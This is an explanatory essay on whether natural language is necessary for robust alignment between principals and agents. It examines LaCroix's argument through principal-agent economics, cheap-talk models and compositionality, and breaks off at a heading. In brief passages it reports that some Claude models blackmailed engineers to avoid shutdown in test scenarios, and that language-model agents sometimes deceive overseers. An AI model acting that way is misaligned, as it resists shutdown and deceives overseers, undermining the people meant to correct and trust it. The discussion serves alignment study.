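# Is natural language necessary for robust alignment between agents?

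## The claim that alignment needs language, and what its terms mean

Alignment is the degree to which one agent pursues what another wants it to pursue. The term is most common in artificial intelligence research, where people worry that a capable system will pursue something other than what its makers or users want. The problem predates computers and arises wherever one party acts for another. Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that a principal and an agent can reach a high degree of alignment only if they can communicate in language.

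### Ways of handing over a task

Suppose a homeowner goes abroad for a month and leaves a sitter in charge. The owner is the principal, the sitter is the agent, and the owner has several ways to get across how the house should run. The obvious one is to tell the sitter or leave a note. The owner could also do the evening round of locks, blinds and cat food while the sitter watches, or point to the better of two photographs of the living room. The owner could even do nothing and let the sitter draw conclusions from the house, where the shoes stand in pairs by the door and the piano has no dust on it.

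Each of these is a channel, which is any way that information about goals passes from one agent to another. AI researchers use versions of all of them. A demonstration is behaviour from which an observer can learn what to do or what somebody wants. Preference data are records of which option a person judged better. The machine is usually supposed to learn a reward function from them, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for better ones. LaCroix mostly uses the broader term "objective function", which covers any quantity a system is built to maximise or minimise, and stresses that it is only ever a proxy for what the principal wants.

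Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one piece of mathematics covers all these channels. They treat whatever the person does as a choice *c* from a set of options *C*. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, links each option to a course of action that the robot could take. The person need not choose perfectly, only more often well than badly:

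$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

*r* is the person's reward function, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the owner values an aired living room at 2 and a stuffy one at 1, the owner picks the photograph with the open window 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 per cent when β is 3. The sitter infers the owner's preference from these choices. Suppose "likes fresh air" and "likes the windows shut" seemed equally likely at the start, and the owner's preference is equally strong either way. When β is 1, one choice of the open window raises the probability of "likes fresh air" to 73 per cent, and a second raises it to 88 per cent.

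The channels differ in their *C* and ψ. For a comparison, *C* is the two options shown. For a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done. The tidy shoes count too, because their position results from somebody's choices, and a robot can consider what preferences would have led to it. For a sentence, *C* is all the sentences the speaker could have said, and the grounding function ψ maps each one to the courses of action that fit it.

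So the formula treats words the same way it treats shoes. This is a useful starting point for LaCroix's question but doesn't answer it, because two channels can obey the same equation and carry very different amounts of information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. The reward function has three weights, for keeping off the rug, for keeping it clean and for reaching the goal. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and chooses the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that favors walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. A full demonstration rules out more, because the routes the person didn't take include some that never reach the goal.

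A sitter can learn a lot from a few observations like these when there are only three weights, but an owner's wishes about a house are more complicated. Some are conditional (open the windows, unless it's humid), some concern things that may never happen, and some concern people the sitter has not met. The formula also takes ψ as given, so someone must already know which actions a sentence picks out, or which alternatives the owner had in mind when closing the blinds. Much of that knowledge is common ground, meaning the concepts, perceptions and background facts that two parties share and know they share.

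### The claim and its history

LaCroix set out the thesis in a 2022 preprint, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. A revised, peer-reviewed version, *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in December 2024. LaCroix's 2025 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, covers the same ground in its tenth chapter, "Normativity and Language", which has sections on language in human value alignment, information transfer and objective functions as proxies.

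In the article, LaCroix states the thesis as follows: "Linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment." In the preprint, LaCroix gives two other wordings and treats all three as equivalent. One is that robust alignment between actors is possible only if they can communicate linguistically. The other is the contrapositive, "Without natural language, robust value alignment is not possible." This necessity claim is meant to hold for any two agents, and LaCroix applies it to interactions between people as much as to those between people and machines.

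LaCroix's main argument draws on economics. It holds that delegation goes wrong chiefly because one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, and that only language can close this gap when it is large and complex. The terms "principal" and "agent" are therefore central to LaCroix's definition of the alignment problem for AI, which arises when a human principal delegates a task to an artificial agent. Nyrup (2026), reviewing the book in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, likes the emphasis on delegation but doubts that the analogy with human agents is very close. A human agent usually knows more than the principal about the agent's own conduct and abilities, whereas an AI system may lack this knowledge or be unable to use it as a person would. This objection applies more to the argument than to the thesis, because stating the thesis requires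 only that one party delegates a task and the other carries it out.

Some researchers suspect that mastering language is "AI-complete", an informal term for a problem as hard as building human-level AI. If it is, and if LaCroix is right that robust alignment requires language, then nobody could robustly align a system until it was about as capable as a person. In the preprint, LaCroix points out that this threatens to be circular, because the alignment meant to make such a system controllable would arrive only after the system itself. Language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that companies then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They plainly produce fluent language, which complicates the argument, but LaCroix denied in 2024 that they had linguistic abilities in the sense the claim requires.

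### A necessary condition

The claim that language is necessary for robust alignment means that robust alignment cannot exist without it. The claim does not imply that language is enough to produce alignment. Two people can talk every day for years and still want incompatible things, and a sitter who was left a clear note can still throw a party. LaCroix says explicitly that language is not sufficient, and that it need not be the only necessary condition. Cases where people communicate well but remain misaligned are therefore not evidence against the claim. A sitter who reads the note and does everything right is only weak evidence for it, because we don't know what the sitter would have done without the note.

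Robust alignment between agents who cannot communicate in language would count against the claim. If the sitter and the owner never discuss the house, but could have, they still satisfy the condition as LaCroix words it. This wording excludes a lot of apparently relevant evidence, such as people who cooperate smoothly in silence. It may exclude too much, because LaCroix argues that language transfers information the parties need, and an ability that nobody uses transfers nothing. If the owner and sitter are robustly aligned without using language for the purpose, their case doesn't contradict the claim as worded, but it weakens the reason for believing it. The places to look for a clear counterexample are animals, infants and machines that lack language altogether.

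In the preprint, LaCroix explains "necessary" as a material conditional: if two agents are robustly aligned, then they can communicate linguistically. A material conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. So if no two agents were robustly aligned, this one would be true whether or not alignment requires language. The wordings that include "possible" are stronger because they also cover pairs of agents that don't exist yet. LaCroix needs the stronger reading to warn people about AI systems that nobody has built.

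### What counts as language

LaCroix uses "language" to mean the capacity behind English, Swahili and the sign languages, not any particular language. A deaf owner who signs to a deaf sitter meets the condition as fully as two English speakers do. In the 2024 article, LaCroix treats "linguistic communication" as roughly synonymous with "natural language" and identifies its key feature as compositionality, the property that a complex expression's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.

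That gloss can be read in two ways. Robust alignment might need a channel with enough structure to express finely detailed goals, of which human language is just the best-known example, or it might need human language specifically. A programming language, or a code that two machines developed together, might meet the first requirement but not the second. Evidence that gestures and examples can't express enough would support both readings equally, so it can't by itself establish the narrower one, which LaCroix commits to in the contrapositive wording. Both readings also differ from the weaker claim that language is useful.

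### Two senses of "robust"

LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of degree. Robust alignment is alignment close enough to perfect for the stakes. If the sitter only has to water some ferns, rough agreement with the owner about how often to water them is enough. But a sitter who has to give the owner's diabetic cat insulin twice a day is not robustly aligned if they share the owner's wishes only nine times out of ten, because the cat may die the tenth time.

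Machine-learning researchers generally use "robust" differently, to mean that alignment holds up in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Programmers train an agent to find its way through mazes, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze the door is red, so an agent that wants doors and an agent that wants red things will both score perfectly. Each agent is then put in a maze where the door is blue and some other objects are red. If the agent heads for the door, Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. If it heads for the red objects, they call it "pseudo-aligned", because its goal agreed with the reward on past data but doesn't agree with it elsewhere.

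An agent can be robustly aligned in either sense without being so in the other. If the red-seeking agent only ever runs in mazes with red doors, the mazes' owner gets exactly what they want every time. Judged by how closely its conduct fits the principal's wishes, the agent is close enough to perfect for any stakes, but it fails Hubinger and colleagues' test. That test compares the agent's goal with the reward that programmers wrote down, and programmers can write down the wrong thing. An agent could pass it by consistently pursuing a badly chosen reward in every new situation, and still be useless to its principal.

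*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of this gap in Anthropic's Claude language models. In fictional test scenarios, some earlier models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial dilemmas similar to those scenarios, and its blackmail rate dropped to near zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models did. Someone who cared only about the blackmail scenarios could call Sonnet 4.5 close to perfect, but someone using the machine-learning sense could not.

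What counts as a counterexample to the necessity claim depends on which definition of robust alignment we use. Suppose a house sitter who shares no language with the owner watches the household for a year, then runs it flawlessly for an uneventful month. On LaCroix's definition, this looks like robust alignment without language, provided the stakes were reasonably high. On the machine-learning definition, we would also need to know what the sitter would do in a situation that never arose during that year, such as a burst pipe. This second standard is harder for a pair without language to meet, so it makes the necessity claim easier to defend. It is also harder for a pair with language to meet, because the owner's instructions may not cover burst pipes either.

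LaCroix doesn't always keep to the official definition. Some of the arguments in the 2024 article rely on the fact that values shift over time and on the need for objectives flexible enough to follow them, which are concerns about new situations. It's reasonable to want both kinds of robustness, but showing that wordless channels handle new situations badly doesn't show that they fall short in familiar ones, which the official definition allows for.

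Tying the bar for robustness to the stakes creates a second difficulty. When the stakes are low, the bar is low too, and robust alignment without language is easy to find. For example, the sitter can see the owner water the ferns on Monday and Thursday and do the same. The claim that robust alignment needs language is therefore false unless it is restricted. In the article, LaCroix restricts it to agents with complex incentives in complex environments, and grants that simple channels are enough to align simple values. The argument's conclusion in the preprint is also about "sufficiently complex (robust)" alignment, as if complexity and robustness were the same thing.

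A task's stakes and its complexity can vary independently. Giving a cat a fixed dose of insulin at eight every morning is a high-stakes task with a very simple goal, and a sitter could learn it from a careful demonstration. Arranging the owner's books in an order that reflects forty years of reading is complicated, but the stakes are low. The argument about detailed goals applies to complicated tasks, whereas the definition of "robust" concerns the stakes, so a fair test needs a task that is both complicated and high-stakes. Before seeing the results, the testers also need to decide how complicated a task must be to count. Otherwise a defender of the claim can dismiss every success without language by saying the task was too simple, which makes the claim impossible to refute.

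### How strong is "necessary"?

Saying that language is necessary for alignment can mean anything from "alignment is impossible without it" to "it would be foolish to attempt alignment without it". At least three strengths of this claim matter here, and LaCroix's arguments don't all support the same one.

On the strongest reading of the claim, robust alignment is impossible without linguistic communication, whatever other abilities it also requires. This is LaCroix's official position. A single counterexample would refute it, even a rare, expensive or contrived one. Suppose a robot without language hands a complicated and dangerous job to an exact copy of itself, and the copy does precisely what the first robot would have done. If this counts as delegation, one such pair is enough to refute the claim.

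A weaker reading is that robust alignment without language is impracticable. Perhaps a sitter could learn everything by watching, but it would take ten years, or the sitter would have to see a house fire to find out what the owner would save first. LaCroix's remarks about speed support this reading. It takes longer to work out what people prefer by watching them than by asking, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to collect enough observations. This is a good reason to think that alignment without language is slow and dangerous, but not that it is impossible. The copied robot would not refute this weaker reading. A method would refute it if it worked on the kinds of tasks people really delegate, without too much time, effort or risk, and kept working when others tried it.

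A still weaker claim is that alignment is worse without language, because it is less exact, slower, or more prone to failure. LaCroix argues for something close to this in the 2024 article, writing that if the arguments do not establish necessity, they at least make it plausible that language is "highly valuable" for aligning values. The corresponding phrase in the preprint is "highly effective—if not necessary". A single success without language could not refute this claim, since something highly valuable can still be unnecessary in some cases. Refuting it would take comparisons across a good range of cases, each using the same task and the same learner, in which adding language makes little or no difference. One experiment in which a demonstration works better than an instruction would show only that language's advantage has exceptions.

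A comparison in which instructions work better than demonstrations supports "worse without". If the gap is wide enough and persists however many demonstrations the learner sees, it begins to support "impracticable without". But no number of such comparisons can prove that alignment without language is impossible. To show that, LaCroix needs an argument from principle that some of what a principal wants can't be communicated without language, and the principle offered concerns missing information.

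## The argument from missing information

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* lays out LaCroix's argument from economics in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of information asymmetry, where one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't.
2. Alignment problems have the same structure as principal-agent problems.
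3. So alignment problems are mainly problems of information asymmetry.
4. Solving any such problem takes a capacity to transfer information, and the more complex the missing information, the more powerful the capacity has to be.
5. So alignment takes a capacity to transfer information, and complex alignment takes a powerful one.
6. Language is a uniquely powerful capacity of this kind.
7. So language is necessary for sufficiently complex alignment.

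Steps 3, 5 and 7 are inferences, so the argument rests on the other four. In the preprint, LaCroix calls step 6 perhaps the most contentious of these and step 4 relatively uncontroversial. The 2024 article shortens the argument to three claims: alignment is a principal-agent problem, such problems are about information, and language is uniquely good at transferring information. There, LaCroix describes even the claim about language as uncontroversial. But there is much to dispute in the claims that come before it.

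### Principal-agent problems

The economics here comes largely from a standard textbook, *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001). It distinguishes three ways information can cause problems when one person delegates to another.

Hidden knowledge, which economists also call adverse selection, is something the agent knows but the principal doesn't when they make their deal. For example, a sitter who claims to love cats may be afraid of them. Hidden action, or moral hazard, is something the agent does afterwards, out of the principal's sight. The sitter might watch television instead of checking the locks in the evening. In one of LaCroix's examples, a grocer fills an online order with food that is about to expire.

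Information can also be unverifiable. The owner comes home to a dead orchid, and both the owner and the sitter know why it died, but no court could establish it, so a watering clause in their agreement is worthless. LaCroix counts this as a third kind of asymmetry, which is odd, because the owner and the sitter know the same things. Better communication between them wouldn't help, because the judge is the one who lacks the information.

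In each case, the sitter or the grocer also wants something the principal doesn't. Laffont and Martimort name conflicting objectives and private information as the two basic ingredients of their theory. LaCroix argues that only the private information really matters.

### Values against information

The argument for step 1 goes through four combinations. A principal and an agent have either the same values or different ones, and either one of them is missing relevant information or neither is. LaCroix asks which combinations can produce a principal-agent problem, and answers:

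| | Values aligned | Values misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Full information** | No | No |
| **Missing information** | Yes | Yes |

The answer depends only on the row. LaCroix concludes that information asymmetries are "necessary and sufficient" for generating such problems.

The 2024 article also contains a definition that is hard to reconcile with this. Under LaCroix's "structural definition", the alignment problem can arise whenever the agent's objective function is misaligned with what the principal really wants, *or* there is an information asymmetry between them. If "or" has its usual meaning, a misaligned objective can cause the problem by itself, but according to the table it never can.

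Nyrup finds a further source of trouble in the textbook version of LaCroix's definition, where several principals may want or know different things. Nyrup thinks this stretches the term too far, and would rather reserve "the value alignment problem" for cases where the objective is wrong. Missing information would then be a separate hazard of delegation, and step 3 would be false by definition. LaCroix could reply that this is only a matter of labels, and that we care about whether the agent ends up doing what the principal wants. We have to look at the cells of the table to settle that.

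The bottom-left cell is the surprising one, because there the two parties want the same thing. LaCroix supports this case with a guessing game in which the principal picks a number, the agent guesses it, and both get a prize if the guess is right. If the number is a whole number from 1 to 100, an agent who knows nothing about it wins 1 per cent of the time, even though its interests and the principal's are identical.

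The agent lacks log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the principal can send a single bit, such as whether the number is above 50, the agent's chance doubles to 2 per cent. Six bits raise it to 64 per cent, and seven are enough for certainty. The medium does not matter. The principal could flash a lamp seven times, long or short, hold up one of 100 coloured cards, or point to a square on a ten-by-ten grid. The two have to agree beforehand which card means which number, but a list of 100 cards is not a language, because it has no grammar and nobody could use it to say anything new. The game shows that agents with identical interests still need information, and that any code with 100 signals can provide it.

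We might also wonder whether an agent who guesses wrong is misaligned. A sitter who adores the cat and feeds it salmon, unaware that it's allergic, has made a mistake, but we wouldn't normally say the sitter has the wrong values. The game looks more like an alignment problem if the number stands for something the principal wants. Then the agent is eager to please the principal but doesn't know how, like the sitter who has to work out from two photographs whether the owner likes fresh air. LaCroix's argument is strongest on this reading.

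Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) reject this cell in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, which applies the same economics to systems in which one language model hands out subtasks to others and combines their answers. They write that information asymmetry in isolation is "not problematic", because agents whose incentives are fully aligned will report truthfully. That's right if the agents can report. In the guessing game without cards or lamps, the principal can't pass on the number, so honesty doesn't help. LaCroix is therefore right that a problem can arise here, but for parties who want the same thing, it disappears once they have a channel with enough capacity.

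### Control by contract

The argument depends most on the top-right cell. If misaligned values can cause trouble even when nobody lacks information, then values matter in their own right and step 1 is too strong. LaCroix takes the "no" in this cell from Laffont and Martimort, who observe that if an agent had different aims but no private information, the principal could offer a contract that "perfectly controls the agent".

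Suppose a diligent sitter has a two-in-three chance of keeping the owner's orchids alive for a month, and a lazy one has a one-in-three chance. The sitter values the extra effort of diligence at £10. If the owner can see everything the sitter does, a simple contract can pay £10 for a diligent month and impose a ruinous fine for anything else. The sitter will then behave exactly as the owner would like, while still not caring about orchids.

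If the owner can see only the orchids, the payment has to depend on them. Laffont and Martimort's condition for the sitter to choose diligence comes to

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,(t_{\text{alive}} - t_{\text{dead}}) \ge \psi$$

π₁ and π₀ are the chances that the orchids live with and without the effort, the two *t*'s are the sitter's payments in each case, and ψ is the cost of the effort. A £20 bonus for live orchids and a £10 fine for dead ones just satisfies the condition. A diligent sitter can expect £10, which covers the effort, and a lazy one can expect nothing. The owner gets diligence at the same price as under full information. Laffont and Martimort prove that this holds for any agent who doesn't mind risk and can afford the fine. So, contrary to LaCroix's summary, missing information is not *sufficient* for a problem, even when the two parties want different things.

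All of this relies on bonuses and fines. If the sitter has no money to pay a fine, the worst the owner can do is pay nothing, so the bonus has to rise to £30. The owner then spends £20 on average for £10 worth of effort. If the owner can neither pay nor fine the sitter, both *t*'s are zero and the condition fails whatever the owner knows. Even if cameras gave the owner full information, the orchids would still die two times in three.

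Laffont and Martimort's contracts need a court that will impose penalties. They stress that this assumption is only "apparently innocuous". It looks harmless because nobody in their models ever has to pay a penalty. Near the end of the book, they consider a court that enforces the contract only with probability *p*, and adds a fine *P* when it does. An agent who would lose money by honouring the contract will still honour it if the loss is no more than *pP*/(1 − *p*). With a fine of £10, a court that enforces the contract nine times in ten can hold an agent to a loss of up to £90, while one that enforces it half the time can hold the agent to a loss of up to £10. Without a working court, the principal can only use contracts that the agent would keep anyway.

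The economist Robin Hanson argued that anyone who expects ruinous losses from delegating to AI has to explain why this case differs so much from the ones economists have studied. Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…*, replied that agents in economics also betray their principals fully when they can get away with it. Economists' reassuring results depend on institutions or rivals that stop them.

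Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the economics literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and partly agreed. They think people could enforce contracts with AI systems of roughly human intelligence, perhaps paying them in computing power instead of wages, but not with systems too powerful for any institution to punish. After a long search and asking several specialists, they found only two papers that model an agent more capable than the principal. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and small changes in a model's assumptions can overturn its results.

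That limits what we can conclude from step 2. LaCroix says that alignment problems and principal-agent problems have the same formal structure, but allows that their solutions may differ. A person and an AI system that works for them fit the description of a principal and an agent, but it doesn't follow that a theorem about people who can sue each other also applies to this pair.

The best defence of the top-right cell is that the principal of an AI system may not need a court. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post pointed out that people delegate to software by writing it. The "contract" is then the system's own motivation, and the system has no reason to break it. But this defence assumes that the principal can set the motivation at will. The agent mentioned earlier learned to look for red things when its programmers wanted it to look for doors. Even if they could read its goal perfectly,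 it would still walk past the blue door until they retrained it. Knowing the goal would help them a great deal, but they would also need a way to change it.

LaCroix partly concedes the point in the preprint. Prompted by a remark credited to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, LaCroix grants that a contract must also include rewards or penalties strong enough to shift the agent's aims. (*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, had already compared misaligned AI to contracts that don't cover every case.) LaCroix answers that a penalty can work only if the agent understands it, though simple rewards like food may need no rich communication. This is true, but a clause about fines won't deter a sitter who understands it perfectly and knows that nobody will ever collect them.

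### Information that can stay hidden

According to step 4, solving a problem of missing information requires a capacity to transfer information. The orchid contract is an awkward case for this claim, because the owner never finds out whether the sitter was diligent and doesn't need to. Laffont and Martimort describe a more drastic version, in which the principal sells the whole business to the agent for a fixed sum. If a vineyard's owner sells it to the manager this way, the manager keeps all the profit. The manager therefore makes hundreds of decisions about pruning and picking just as a profit-minded owner would have wanted, even though the former owner knows nothing about them.

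Some information does pass between the parties, since the sitter has to know the terms and the owner has to see the orchids. So a weak form of the first half of step 4 is still true. The second half, that the channel must become more powerful as the missing information becomes more complex, is not true in general. For example, the price of the vineyard is one number, no matter how many decisions it covers.

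This solution works only if the agent tolerates risk and can afford to pay up front, and the principal wants something with a market price. An owner who wants the house kept the way their mother kept it has no profits from that to sell to the sitter. The sitter needs to know how the mother kept it, and LaCroix's claim about complexity is much more plausible for wishes of this kind.

### Who is in the dark?

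A sitter may not know what the owner wants, and the owner may not know what the sitter wants, knows or does. Both are information asymmetries, but removing them requires information to go in opposite directions, and LaCroix's argument moves between them without much notice. Step 1 rests on economics that is mostly about principals who can't see what their agents know or do. Step 6 is attractive because language lets principals describe their goals to an agent in as much detail as they like. If the information missing in step 1 is about the agent, a detailed description of the principal's goals doesn't provide it.

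Nyrup points out that an AI system may lack a human agent's self-knowledge, which is relevant to step 1. A sitter who is afraid of cats knows it, but a language model that is bad at dosing insulin may have no internal record of that weakness to report. Nyrup also warns that relying on the analogy with human agents invites needless anthropomorphism.

LaCroix could reply that it's enough for the principal to be ignorant. The textbook's account of missing information, as Nyrup summarises it, requires only that the principal lack access to facts about the system's behaviour, design, abilities or training data. LaCroix also emphasises the opacity of complex systems. But if the system lacks the information too, conversation between the principal and the system won't help. Someone has to test the system, examine how it works inside, or get the facts from the company that trained it.

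A better reply is that an AI agent can know things its principal doesn't without knowing anything about itself. Rauba and colleagues point out that a language model works from a limited context window, the text it can take in at one time, and that its supervisor may never see what it has read there. An agent that has just gone through 400 files has information about them that the user lacks. This restores a real asymmetry of the kind economists study, but the asymmetry concerns the task. To judge whether the agent is aligned, the principal also needs to know the agent's goals, and Nyrup's doubt still applies to those.

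LaCroix could also reverse the asymmetry and argue that the machine's ignorance of the person's goals is what matters. Nyrup's objection doesn't apply to this version, and language has the most to offer here. But most of the borrowed economics would no longer apply either. Laffont and Martimort do discuss principals with private information, but they describe the work on them as relatively thin. Step 1 would then have to rely on examples like the guessing game, which needed only 100 cards.

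### Talk between parties with different aims

When the agent does know something that the principal needs, a shared language lets the principal ask for it, but whether the answer is useful depends on how far their interests agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an informed party will reveal through what economists call cheap talk, where sending a message has no direct effect on payoffs and commits the sender to nothing.

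Suppose the owner's garden needs an amount θ of paid help this month, equally likely to be anything from 0 (none) to 1 (the most it could need). The sitter can see the garden, but the owner, who is abroad, can't and has to decide how much help to pay for. The owner wants to match θ, while the sitter, who has to live with the garden, would like slightly more, θ + *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the amount the owner pays for and their own ideal.

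The sitter can't credibly report the exact figure. If the owner believed exact reports, the sitter would add *b* to each one, so the owner would stop believing them. But the sitter can credibly say which of a few bands the need falls into, because claiming the next band up would bring far more help than even the sitter wants.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives where the bands begin and end. The owner responds to each message with the midpoint of its band. At the boundary between two bands, the sitter must be indifferent between the owner's two responses, so the sitter's ideal has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. That gives a rule for finding each boundary from the two before it:

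$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

When *b* is 1/20, the bands can run from 0 to 2/15 (about 0.13), from there to 7/15 (about 0.47), and from there to 1. In effect, the sitter can say "little", "some" or "a lot", and the owner responds with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A fourth band won't fit, because the first boundary would have to lie below zero. An owner who hears nothing should choose 0.5, for an average squared error of about 0.083. If the sitter uses even these three words honestly, the error falls to about 0.016. But as *b* grows, fewer bands fit, and once it reaches 1/4 nothing the sitter says is informative.

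The results hold for any set of messages. The sitter could send a figure to ten decimal places or a long letter about the hedges, and the owner would still learn no more than three words could convey. If the two had identical interests, the sitter could reveal the exact need, and if their interests were directly opposed, talk would be worthless to both. The same problem arises when the owner sends the message. An owner who knows that the sitter prefers a slightly lower standard of tidiness has a reason to exaggerate the standard they want, and the sitter has a reason to discount what the owner says.

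So two parties need fairly similar aims before a shared language can convey much information between them, which complicates the hope that language will make their aims similar. The model assumes a calculating speaker whose claims nobody can check, and not every AI system fits that description. But Rauba and colleagues cite recent evidence that language-model agents, though fluent in English, sometimes disclose information selectively or deceive the people overseeing them when their objectives conflict.

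Later economists found ways around the limit. The owner can get honest reports from two informants if the owner can respond to disagreement in a way that both dislike. A speaker may also reveal more when there are several issues to talk about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and wants to sell only one, facing a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better, since either sale is equally welcome, but can't credibly say that both are wonderful. In Wolitzky's version, identifying the better good, which the seller could also do by pointing, raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

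## Compositional structure and whether only natural language has it

Step 6 of LaCroix's argument is that language is a uniquely powerful way to transfer information. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* supports this mostly by comparing people with other animals. Honeybees dance to show where food is, and some monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but no animal communication system studied so far combines signals the way human language does.

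That comparison covers only channels that evolved. It leaves out those that people have designed, such as computer code, and those that neural networks have developed on their own. Even if language is the most powerful channel, it may not be necessary, because a less powerful one may be enough. LaCroix has to identify something that complicated goals require and only language provides, and the main candidate is compositionality.

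### Codes with and without parts

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described a very simple kind of communication, now known as a signalling game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both win if the action suits the state. Suppose the owner knows whether the cat should get wet or dry food, and leaves a red or blue lid on the counter. As with the coloured cards in the guessing game, either colour can stand for either food, as long as the owner and whoever feeds the cat agree beforehand.

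The lids have no meaningful parts, so the sitter has to learn each one separately. This is easy with two kinds of food, but goals multiply quickly. Suppose the owner's wishes for an evening have five features (heating, lights, music, windows and the cat's supper), and each feature has four possible settings. The number of different evenings the owner might want is

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 4^5 = 1{,}024$$

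A code without parts needs 1,024 signals, while a code with parts needs only 20 words, one for each setting, and uses five of them in each message. The sitter has far less to learn with the second code, although a message in either code carries the same ten bits, enough to pick one evening out of 1,024. Four well-chosen messages can introduce all 20 words, provided the sitter knows which word concerns which feature. The sitter can then understand the other 1,020 messages, including ones the owner has never sent. In the code without parts, the sitter can't understand a new signal until somebody explains it. If the owner adds a sixth feature with four settings, the first code grows to 4,096 signals and the second to 24 words.

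The 20-word code is compositional, since each message gets its meaning from its parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* applies the term to any symbolic system that works this way, not just natural languages. The code is also systematic, because anyone who understands "warm house, dim lights" and "cool house, bright lights" will understand "warm house, bright lights". But it isn't productive, because it can express only 1,024 messages. Productivity requires rules that speakers can reapply to the phrases those rules produce, as in "the sister of the man who owns the dog that barks". Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that such rules give people a potentially infinite range of expression from finite learning.

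The owner could also print the 20-word code as a form with five rows of four boxes to tick. The form would let the sitter understand combinations that nobody had used before, even though it isn't a natural language.

### "Never", "unless" and "if she had asked"

The form combines its parts in the simplest possible way, so "warm, dim and quiet" picks out the evenings that are all three. LaCroix calls this trivial composition. The kind that matters for LaCroix's thesis is richer and depends on function words such as "the", "not" and "if", which change what the other words contribute. Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Paying Attention to Function Words*, illustrates their role with Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", where a reader who doesn't know what a tove is can still tell that some toves did something in the wabe.

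Function words such as "never", "unless" and "if" let an owner express wishes that no single action can show. If the sitter sees the owner walk past the cellar door one evening without opening it, the owner may never want anybody to open it, or may just not have needed anything from the cellar that night. The sitter also sees the owner open the windows, which fits "always open the windows" as well as "open them unless it's humid". To tell these apart, the sitter would have to see a humid evening too and notice that humidity made the difference. "I'd have lent the neighbour my ladder if she had asked" is harder still to show, because it describes something that didn't happen, but the sitter can infer from it what to do when the neighbour asks for the wheelbarrow.

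We can put a number on what one evening leaves open. Suppose the owner's wishes depend on whether it's humid, whether there are guests and whether the cat is ill, which makes eight kinds of evening. A complete rule for the house assigns one of the 1,024 goals to each kind, so the number of possible rules is

$$1{,}024^8 = 2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

A sitter who watches one evening learns one of the eight assignments, which leaves 2⁷⁰ possible rules. But if that was an ordinary evening without guests, the sitter can work out the other seven from the sentence "do the same every night, unless there are guests, and then have the lights bright."

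No code can make all of these rules short. If every rule is equally likely, picking one out takes about 80 bits on average, the same as listing eight separate goals. Function words allow short descriptions only of rules that have a pattern. LaCroix says that language lets people communicate goals "to an arbitrary degree of specificity". This is true in the sense that a speaker can always add another clause, but a sufficiently irregular set of goals will still take a very long description.

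### Logic and computer code

Logicians have symbols for all three of the owner's difficult wishes. In temporal logic, □ means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so "never open the cellar" becomes □¬(cellar open). "Keep the windows open unless it's humid" becomes

$$\Box(\neg\,\text{humid} \rightarrow \text{windows open})$$

Lewis also developed a logic for sentences like "I'd have lent it if she had asked". Roughly, that sentence is true if, among the situations where the neighbour asks, the owner lends the ladder in those most like the real one. Programming languages can also express "never" and "unless", and programmers can combine smaller expressions into larger ones without limit.

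These languages arguably fit the definition of compositionality better than English does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in a compositional language, a sentence's meaning can't depend directly on what someone said earlier, what the speaker intends or what is in view. The meaning of "Put it back where it was" seems to depend on all three.

LaCroix argues that some objectives are difficult or impossible to write in a programming language. Early AI researchers tried to write explicit rules for everything a system should do, but there were too many contingencies to cover. This is a fair point about code, but a lack of compositionality can't explain the difficulty, because code is compositional. A programmer who wants a robot to keep the living room cosy has to define "cosy". English doesn't define it either, but another person already knows how to apply the word. LaCroix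 also observes that much intuitive knowledge is hard to put into "verbally expressible rules", which is as much a problem for natural language as for code. If natural language has an advantage here, it comes from the shared experience that lets people apply its words.

Two programs can exchange instructions in code without using natural language. A defender of step 6 could answer that people learn programming languages from books and teachers who use natural language, but this shows at most that people needed natural language to create and learn programming languages.

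### Codes that neural networks invent

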